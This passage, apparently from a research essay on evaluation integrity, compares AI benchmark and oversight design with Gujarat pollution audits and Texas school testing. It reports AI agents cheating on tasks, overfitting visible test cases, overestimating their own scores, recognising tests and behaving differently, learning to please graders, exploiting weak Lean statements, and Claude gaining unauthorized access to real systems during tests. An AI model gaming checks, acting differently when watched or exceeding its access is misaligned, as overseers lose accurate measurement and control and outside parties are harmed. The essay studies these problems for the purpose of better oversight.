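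Hoang's result is a good reason to be careful with the word "cheating", because a model trained to use tools might reasonably treat them as part of its ability. Similarly, when AISI asked models about their own behaviour, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules. But a misunderstanding can still ruin a metric, since a chess score earned by an engine is wrong even if the model interpreted the rules as allowing one.

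The studies also count different things. AISI counts attempts, including those that fail, and treats its figures as minimums because its AI monitor may miss some. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) counted only successes. On a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, it identified three successful solutions taken from the internet for GPT-5 and one for o3. These low counts are consistent with AISI's finding that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one task set. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheat alone often do so after seeing a teammate's exploit.

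In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies on evaluation and safety and chose not to combine effects from incompatible protocols. It seems right to treat cheating rates the same way. Comparisons within one study, such as Thaman's results before and after hardening, are much more informative because the tasks and the definition of an exploit stay the same.

### A test built to be hard to fake

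If ordinary tests are easy to fake, one response is to build better ones. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) does this for 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database, designing an electric aircraft and sizing concrete buildings. An agent gets between 4 and 18 hours per task, along with a starting solution, documentation and, usually, some example cases.

When the agent submits, the system keeps only the files that the task asked for and freezes them. A separate, offline machine runs those files with a clean copy of the checking code and scores them on cases that the agent could neither see nor query. For example, a simulator flies the aircraft through 34 hidden flights with different missions and wind. The scores come from running or measuring the work, never from an AI judge's opinion.

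Cole and colleagues also tried to exploit their own tests before using them, by telling agents to get the highest score they could without doing the engineering. In some trials, the agents could see the checking code. Three people had to approve each task. About 400 tasks passed the automated checks, but only the best 26 went into the benchmark. After the evaluation, AI reviewers read every run, and people checked each suspected exploit that was counted.

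Fourteen models made eight attempts at each task, 2,912 in all. In only 38 attempts (1.3%) did the model try to get the score without doing the intended work. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, and no search for hidden answers succeeded. Some agents exploited weaknesses in the tasks themselves, which earned a little credit in eight attempts. Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero, which lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. The isolated grader therefore worked very well against bypassing, and people caught the few exploits that got past it.

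Fitting the visible cases was a much bigger problem. On the 21 tasks where the comparison was possible, finished work scored on average 18 points higher on the cases the agents had seen than on the hidden ones. If the visible cases had determined the grades, the three strongest models would have averaged 64 instead of 48. Gemini 4 Argon, with a gap of 35 points, would have moved from eighth place to fifth. On a task that involved turning technical drawings into three-dimensional parts, its best attempt reproduced two example parts perfectly but scored 0.14 and 0.00 out of 1 on similar hidden parts.

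Bad engineering doesn't account for all of the 18-point gap. In two tasks the hidden cases deliberately came from new machines or new regions, and without those tasks the average gap is 12 points. The gap was at most 3.1 points on five of the nine tasks where the visible and hidden cases came from the same source. Still, real use often brings conditions missing from the examples. On the software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden workloads.

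When Cole and colleagues asked the models to predict the hidden scores of their own runs, the models overestimated them by 21 points on average. On two tasks, agents got another hour to work on a finished solution, and some were told to test every change against the visible cases. The agents told to test kept the original solution more often but scored no better. In nearly nine out of ten continuations that lowered the hidden score, the visible score stayed the same or rose.

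The visible score was still useful for choosing between attempts. Picking the best of eight by visible score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random pick, about half of what a perfect choice would have gained. This is the expected result of mild selection on an imperfect proxy. But the benefit shrank on tasks with larger gaps. In one task, every solution had a perfect visible score, so the score could not be used to choose between them.

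In the effort model's terms, OWE-Bench reduced the reward for faking without making faking harder. A program that fits only the examples is as easy to write as before, but it no longer scores well. This protects the leaderboard, but it doesn't give the agent a way to tell real gains from fake ones while it works. A customer who sees only the visible cases has the same problem.

The hidden cases are also a proxy, because they are finite and chosen by people, and some of the outcomes are simulated. A building that passes in simulation might not stand if it were built. The agents in this experiment got one grade at the end and could not use it to improve. If a developer trained a model repeatedly on the hidden scores, the model could start to fit those cases as well. Cole and colleagues have released the tasks with a marker that lets developers remove them from training data, but this helps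 only if developers remove them. The method also requires someone to specify in advance how to recognize a good result, which is possible for a database but much harder for, say, a plan to improve a school.

### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics may offer the hardest outcome to fake. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people or AI systems write a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. The proof has to cover every case, so an AI can't pass by fitting a list of examples. A persuasive style doesn't help, and anyone with the files can run the check again.

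Lean's proof checker also stays reliable under optimization pressure. A model that searches through a million possible proofs will produce many bad ones, but Lean rejects them. Barring a bug in the kernel, any proof it accepts is valid, however hard the model searched. Most proxies get less reliable under such a search because it also selects for their errors, but Lean has almost no errors to select.

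In November 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, along with a version for the proof checker Lean (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). The question had been open since the late 1970s and concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers.

Choosing one entry from each row of a grid, with no two in the same column, and multiplying them gives one product. The permanent is the sum of the products for every possible choice. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them. A grid with 30 rows has more than 10³² products, but the minus signs make shortcuts possible, so a computer can find the determinant in tens of thousands of steps. The theorem rules out any comparable shortcut for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power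 of the grid's size. Testing could not establish this, since there are infinitely many possible methods to try.

Lean's kernel checks proofs and not statements, as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains, so it can't confirm that a formal statement means what its readers think it means. For example, suppose the formal version of VP ≠ VNP had left subtraction out of its definition of a "computation". Lean would still accept a correct proof of that statement, but the theorem would be far weaker, and mathematicians have known it for decades.

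*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses a theorem from introductory analysis to illustrate the problem: a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum in that set. (On the number line, a compact set is bounded and includes its endpoints.) Three Lean versions of the theorem look plausible, and Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements.

- The faithful version requires the set to contain at least one point, and states that some point x has a value at least as high as every other point's.
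- Another version forgets to require a point. It is false, because an empty set has no maximum.
- A third version reverses the order: for every point y, some point x has a value at least as high. This is trivially true, since x can be y itself.

A false statement does limited damage as long as nobody assumes it, because no proof of it will pass. The trivial statement is more dangerous because it would be the easiest of the three for an AI system rewarded for accepted proofs, and its proof would earn the same certificate as a proof of the real theorem. This again gets around the grader, even though the grader works perfectly.

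Such errors are common when AI systems translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured how many of eight systems' statements Lean accepted and how many also matched the original meaning. The two rates differed by 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. The paper's own agent had the largest difference, with 87.2% accepted and 57.7% judged faithful. Judgments of faithfulness are imperfect, but for seven of the eight systems most of the difference came from real translation errors.

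In long research projects, too, valid proofs can establish less than the intended theorem. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), some statements assumed facts that the theorem was supposed to derive, and some definitions excluded cases it was supposed to cover.

The danger depends on who writes the statement. If mathematicians write it before the AI starts, the AI can influence only the proof, and Lean's acceptance is very strong evidence. The check is much weaker if the same AI chooses both the statement and the proof. For a famous problem, many experts can read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof, so *VP ≠ VNP* is safer than a routine lemma in the middle of a large AI-written project, where perhaps nobody reads the statement.

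Software can narrow the remaining gap. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that links the claims in a paper to their Lean versions. A language model judges whether a Lean statement matches the paper but does not determine whether the proof is valid, so its mistakes can mislabel a statement's meaning but can't turn an unproved result into a proved one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that no current AI translator can guarantee a faithful match. It also warns that a correct Lean proof can lend credibility to a flawed explanation written for human readers.

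Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem was worth proving. A university that paid its mathematicians per verified theorem would soon have many correctly proved but useless theorems.

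## Is the measurer still independent of the system it measures?

A test that is hard to fake gives little protection if the people who run it gain from misreporting the result. The Ethiopian vaccination figures suggested this, but they came from two sources that differed in several ways. A cleaner comparison comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where four economists changed how factories got their pollution auditors.

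### The Gujarat audit experiment

From 1996, Gujarat required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured air and water pollutants and sent the readings to the state's pollution control board. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. Even so, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all said the readings were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

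The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half of them spent 2009 and 2010 under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Everyone knew the 20% figure, but these "backchecks" came unannounced.
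- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also backchecked plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, and 73% as only just within it. In the backchecks, 59% of the plants were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

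The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants where it was assigned at random and paid from the pool. The incentives therefore caused at least part of the improvement, and more honest firms joining the new system can't explain all of it.

Pollution from the factories also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of water pollution, the standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre and the legal limit was 30, so a fifth of a standard deviation exceeds the entire limit. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for them. The fall in pollution fits the effort model, which predicts that more effort goes into real work when faking is less rewarding. The pollution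 figures come from a survey about six months after the last audit, so good behaviour on audit days is unlikely to explain them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts only as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus mattered. But every auditor in the new system got the bonus scheme at the same time, so there was no randomly chosen group without it for comparison. There are also good reasons to think the parts depend on each other. A higher fee achieves little if the factory can add a bribe to it, and backchecks achieve little if a reputation for leniency still brings in customers. A randomly assigned auditor who can't afford the laboratory tests will still make up the numbers.

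Increasing inspections alone had less effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report by the same team, describes a second experiment that roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four a year per plant. Inspectors cited more violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a sanction.

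### When the developer chooses the evaluator

A factory owner could influence the auditor, but the smoke was the same whoever measured it. In AI evaluation, the developer can influence the evaluator, and the model can also respond to being measured. An evaluator can therefore be independent of the company and still get a misleading result from the model.

The company's influence is the more familiar problem. AI developers assess many of their own models' risks and decide what outsiders see. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models is low. Claude, the family of models being assessed, reviewed the risk assessment, and the report includes that review.

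The nonprofit METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment, meaning models that act on unintended aims. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

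An auditor in the old Gujarat system had good reason to avoid writing sentences like these. But the conditions of the review were poor. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that its feedback changed none of their conclusions. Still, even an unused veto weakens the evidence, because the public can't know which other reviews a company might have blocked, or how carefully a reviewer chose words to get the client's approval.

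The terms have since improved. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic gave up its veto over their conclusions, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. However, they work on Anthropic's equipment, and the company can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These arrangements seem to leave the evaluators fairly dependent on Anthropic operationally.

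Anthropic soon used its right to redact. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The study states its overall conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. This is a respectable reason, since many people who worry about AI risk also want to avoid speeding up the race. But the redactions prevent readers from checking METR's judgment, and METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

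Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outside scientists can evaluate the evaluators (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't easily tell whether its investigation was careful or lenient. METR did at least have the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's conclusions depended on what was removed. Such disclosures show readers where evidence is missing.

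*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) is more hostile and answers no for three reasons: METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and METR's people are too close to the people they assess. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties, such as having lived with or dated someone at the audited firm, would normally have to step aside.

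METR's record is some evidence against the worry about friendliness. In May, METR (2026) publicly found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a concern that an evaluator trying only to please Anthropic would be unlikely to raise.

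The objection about authority is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But an AI company, unlike a bank, can send its evaluators home after a critical report unless a law or contract prevents it. Staff numbers also matter, as the audit fee did in Gujarat, because an audit without enough resources is mostly a formality.

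Outside scrutiny can help even before the evaluator has read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which staff came across in August while assembling files for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, but it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first filter had flagged. That reliance is a separate weakness, because similar models may overlook the same things.

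### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It is a problem if it makes the model behave differently, the way seeing a speed camera makes drivers slow down. Anthropic's August report lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Even if a model suspects a test in most evaluations, that alone doesn't show how misleading the results are. That depends on how often the model has the same suspicion during real work, and on what it does about it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks when it suspects nothing and never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in a share *a* of tests and a share *b* of real tasks, then

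- the tests show a misbehaviour rate of 5% × (1 − *a*), and
- the real rate is 5% × (1 − *b*).

With *a* = 90% and *b* = 20%, the measured rate is 0.5% and the real rate is 4%, so the tests understate the problem eightfold. If a new version recognizes 99% of tests and is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls to 0.05%. The model then looks ten times safer, although its real behaviour has not changed.

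If the model were also suspicious in 90% of its real tasks, both rates would be 0.5% and the test would be accurate. The suspicion would also make the model safer, just as factory owners have more reason to follow the rules when an inspector could come any day. An evaluator therefore needs to know the difference between *a* and *b*, but counting suspicious remarks during tests measures only *a*, and may not do so reliably, since a model might recognize a test without mentioning it.

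A test result could also be too pessimistic, because a model that thinks nothing is at stake may behave worse than it would in real work. That belief is itself dangerous if it is mistaken and developers connect the test to the outside world, as Anthropic's four incidents show. In all four, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misconfiguration, the systems it broke into were real.

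Even an independent and completely impartial evaluator gets the same distorted result from an artificial test as the developer would, but an impartial evaluator can admit it. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that the results were unusable. By contrast, auditors in the old Gujarat system who lacked a proper reading tended to report one just below the legal limit. A missing number is much less harmful than an invented one, but it still leaves the public without a measurement. If a metric produces no usable values for new models, it has stopped working, even if everyone involved is honest.

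### When training teaches the model what its grader wants

The grader is the program, model or person that scores an AI system's work. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior the grader scores highly, and the developer hopes that the model learns to do good work. The model might instead learn to predict what the grader will score highly and produce that. As long as the grader gives high scores to good work, nobody can tell the two apart from the model's behavior.

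Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell whether a model is following its grader or its users and developers. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. For example, if a model believes that its users prefer short answers and its grader favors long ones, and it writes long answers, it is following the grader.

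Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Since all the versions came from the same run, the additional training is the most natural explanation. However, the study followed only one run of one model, deliberately without the safety training a product would normally get, and the researchers had to plant the conflict between grader and users. The result is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to please its grader, but weak evidence about how strongly any released model does so. OpenAI helped to study its own model, which falls short of the Gujarat standard of independence, but it had little reason to invent such an unflattering finding.

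This threat has no close parallel among the factories. An owner might learn over the years which auditors were lenient, but couldn't run the plant a million times and keep whatever settings the auditor liked best. If a developer trains a model on scores from a grader that an outside body built and runs, the grader remains financially independent, but training still pushes the model toward whatever the grader scores highly. Independence therefore requires protecting the grader from the training as well as from the developer.

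Developers need held-out measures that they use only for checking, never as a target. As with OWE-Bench's hidden cases, the protection ends if a developer responds to a bad result by training the model until the result improves. Cotra remarks that it is hard to tell whether companies' good scores on alignment benchmarks reflect anything more than models learning to game the benchmarks during training.

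This conflicts somewhat with Cotra's own case for publishing evidence. If an evaluator publishes its test tasks, outside scientists can check them, but the tasks may end up in the next model's training data. An evaluator could publish old tasks once it has replaced them, much as exam boards release last year's papers. That would allow scrutiny without giving away the current test, although the evaluator would have to keep writing new tasks.

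### How much of the Gujarat system exists for AI

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a useful comparison with Gujarat because its terms are public and unusually favorable to the evaluator.

| Part of the Gujarat system | Anthropic and METR, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| An outside body assigns the auditor at random | No counterpart: Anthropic chooses its evaluators |
| A central pool pays a fee that covers the work | Partial: METR raises donations, but Anthropic provides access, equipment and office space |
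| A separate body makes unannounced backchecks | Partial: evaluators can study real use, but nobody routinely repeats METR's work |
| Pay depends on accuracy | No counterpart |

The lack of random assignment is probably the most serious gap. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with several others. More evaluators would be welcome, but as long as the company picks them, each one knows that a harsh report might affect whether it is invited back. Even a modest version of the Gujarat rule, in which several companies accepted whichever qualified evaluator an outside body sent them, would remove that worry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that one evaluator can work across competitors, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot. But participation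 was voluntary, so a company with something to hide could have declined.

Independence also depends on who sets the date of a check. In Gujarat, auditors and factories scheduled the regular visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its filters for the day. AI companies choose when to launch a product, and a check at launch covers only the model they are about to release. In a progress report for its supporters, METR (2026) says it prefers periodic assessments of a whole company, which can include models that staff already use but the public may not see for months.

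Paying evaluators for accuracy requires something to check their answers against. The Gujarat researchers had a second reading of the same chimney ten days later. When METR judges that the risk of a catastrophe is low, a year without one proves very little, because a one-in-ten risk would usually produce the same outcome. Evaluators could still earn a bonus for narrower, checkable predictions, such as how often a coding agent will tamper with its tests in the first month after release.

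The backcheck seems to be the part of the Gujarat audits most worth copying. It tested whether the auditor had reported honestly, and it measured the factory on a day the owner had not prepared for. In AI evaluation, a check can do one without the other. A second evaluator who repeats METR's analysis with the same files would test METR's judgment, but if the files came from staged tests that the model recognized, both evaluators would reach the same wrong answer.

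A backcheck works on a factory because it needs no staging. Engineers arrive on an ordinary working day and sample whatever is coming out of the chimney. The owner can't tell in advance which day they will come, so the only way to clean up for backchecks is to clean up all the time. In a staged test, a model reads the whole task before it acts, so any clue that the situation is artificial can change its behaviour.

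An evaluator can regain the factory's advantage by choosing the sample after the work is finished. Suppose the evaluator draws 10,000 of last month's real coding jobs at random and reads the transcripts. Nothing in those jobs could have signaled to the model that they would be checked, because nobody had chosen them yet. The possibility of checks could still lead the model to behave well on every job, but a backcheck is meant to have that effect.

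In a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks. Public use is a weaker check than a random sample because users notice only some failures and report even fewer, but the model can't identify which users will complain.

For a proper backcheck, the evaluator would itself have to draw the sample from a complete set of records. Anthropic's missing transcripts show how easily a set can be incomplete even when nobody is hiding anything. Customers would also have to accept that outsiders might read their work, or the evaluator would need a way to remove private details. Whoever reads the transcripts must be able to recognize misbehaviour, which gets harder as the work gets longer and more technical. And the developer must not train the model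 on the results, because the backcheck would then become another grader that the model is optimized to satisfy.

Rare misbehaviour is also hard for human evaluators to rule out. If an evaluator reads *n* randomly chosen transcripts and finds no misbehaviour, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Ten thousand clean transcripts therefore rule out rates above roughly one in 3,000. That bound is useful when checking whether a coding agent alters its tests, but ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million transcripts, which only an automated reader could read.

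Backchecks also come after the event. If a factory exceeds its limit for ten days, a fine and a new filter can mostly keep the damage from growing. But if a model did something irreversible, such as helping to release a dangerous pathogen, even a perfect record of it would come too late. For failures like that, evaluators have to rely on staged tests before the model's release, which are the tests a model is most likely to recognize.

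## Do several indicators still catch what one misses?

Overlapping indicators protect a goal because faking all of them is much harder than faking one. A shop manager who overstates the month's sales, for example, will have too much stock in the storeroom and too little money in the bank. To hide the fraud, the manager also has to fake the stock count and the bank statement, and each takes work and adds a chance of getting caught.

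### Two tests in Texas

In the 1990s, Texas students had to pass a state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), to graduate from high school. The scores also affected the evaluations, and sometimes the pay, of teachers and principals. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Some Texas students also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test that carried no rewards or penalties.

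*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000), a RAND study, compared the two tests. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by only 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of color, about as much as in the rest of the country. For scale, the difference in reading scores between small and large classes in a Tennessee study was about 0.25. The gap between black and white students shrank on the state test and grew slightly on NAEP, leaving it half as large on the state test as on NAEP.

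NAEP also showed that some of the improvement was real. Texas fourth graders' math scores on it rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations, clearly more than scores nationwide, though they rose even more on the state test.

Drilling is a plausible explanation for the mismatch. Texas published its questions after each test, and the next year's questions were similar. NAEP was harder to coach for, because outsiders chose the schools and each student answered only a sample of the questions. But Klein and colleagues did not establish the cause. The two tests covered somewhat different content and, in math, somewhat different years, and a mismatch alone can't show which test measured progress accurately. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* recounts that another RAND team had celebrated Texas's gains on NAEP. The two teams disagreed about how good the NAEP results were, which doesn't explain why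 gains on the state test were so much larger.

A smaller comparison suggests that the distortion was in the school averages. About 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools took three additional tests a few weeks after the state test. The schools' averages on these three tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with each other, but only −0.07 to 0.21 with the state test. For individual students, the correlations with the state test were 0.42 to 0.53. The state test gave some idea of which students were strong but almost none of which schools were, and schools were under pressure to raise their averages. The 20 schools were not a representative sample, so this evidence is only suggestive.

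### What rewards do to unmeasured work

If Texas had also rewarded NAEP scores, teachers would have had a reason to drill for both tests, and the mismatch that caused concern might have disappeared. Rewarding a second test also doesn't help the parts of education that neither test measures.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes what happens to those parts. In its main model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, how tiring the work is depends only on the total effort, and the worker is willing to do a certain amount without a bonus. Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary willingly works 40 hours a week and splits them between basic skills and creative thinking as the school asks. The school then adds a bonus for basic-skills scores but can't measure creative thinking. Drill and discussion are equally tiring, but only drill now earns extra money,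 so the teacher moves all 40 hours to drill and perhaps adds a few more.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus. The result is this extreme because time spent on one task is taken from the other. If teaching basic skills also makes it easier to teach creative thinking, the case for a bonus is stronger.

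A developer who trains a model on a score can't use the equivalent of a fixed wage, because the score drives the training. The nearest option is to weaken the incentive, commonly by subtracting from the score a KL penalty that grows as the model's answers move away from those it gave before training. This preserves some of the good behavior that the score doesn't measure, but gives up some of the improvement the score could have brought.

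### How many graders are there really?

AI developers often use several graders, usually language models that score or compare answers, so that one might catch what another misses. This helps less when the graders have correlated error, meaning they make mistakes on the same answers.

Suppose each of n graders has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance σ²(1 + (n−1)ρ)/n. With m fully independent graders, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent graders:

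m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, five graders count as about 1.67 independent graders. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, which is 2 here, so adding more such graders never raises m above 2.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 3 graders | 5 graders | 9 graders | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 3.57 | 5.00 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 1.69 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.80 | 2 |

The middle row uses measurements from Kohli (2026). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine language models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test had 1,000 sentence pairs, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8%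 for the best single model. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, and all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one pair.

Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most strongly correlated pair, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step made things slightly worse, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed little of the gap. By a rough estimate, ten people would have counted as 5.8 votes on the same task.

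Some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.67 independent votes. The models are also a little old, and the task was simple classification, so the exact figure may not apply to other tasks, such as code review.

Shared mistakes are common elsewhere too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of that gap is expected, since some wrong answers look plausible to almost everyone. The more worrying result is that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even after accounting for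 whether they came from the same company. A panel of stronger models therefore makes fewer mistakes, but its members are more likely to share the mistakes they do make.

Shared errors persist in newer work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

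### Do judges favor models like themselves?

As Kim and colleagues showed, a model grading other models accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates many weaker models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time, but on the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

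Judges may also favor their own family's answers, beyond sharing the same mistakes, but this is harder to establish because those answers may simply be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. Across four model families, a family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other three. Controlling for human ratings did not shrink the effect. Familiarity may explain much of it, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge, word for word.

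Other studies disagree. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality and excluding two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad. *Play Favorites* (2025) found a strong bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the opposite bias in a small Llama model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that a weak judge can look biased just because it makes errors on hard questions. The fair test is whether the judge prefers its own wrong answers to equally wrong answers from a comparable model.

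Hiding which model wrote each answer doesn't seem to fix the bias where it exists. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and showing the judges who had written each answer changed the bias by only about 8%. Favoritism seems to exist in some models but not others, and a developer can deal with it by choosing a judge from another family. Shared errors are the bigger problem because changing families hardly reduces them, as Kohli's panel showed.

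### When an optimizer searches for the shared errors

All of these figures describe how graders behave on ordinary material. An optimizer makes the problem worse because it searches for high-scoring answers, and an answer that fools every grader scores highest. In the effort model, a trick that lifts all five indicators raises their average by 1 per fake unit instead of 0.2, the same as if there were only one indicator.

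Researchers first tested this on language models in 2023, with groups of reward models called ensembles. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with five reward models in place of one. The five had the same training data and differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data. Coste and colleagues tried three ways to combine the scores:

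- averaging them,
- taking the lowest, so that a trick must fool all five,
- averaging them and subtracting points when the five disagree.

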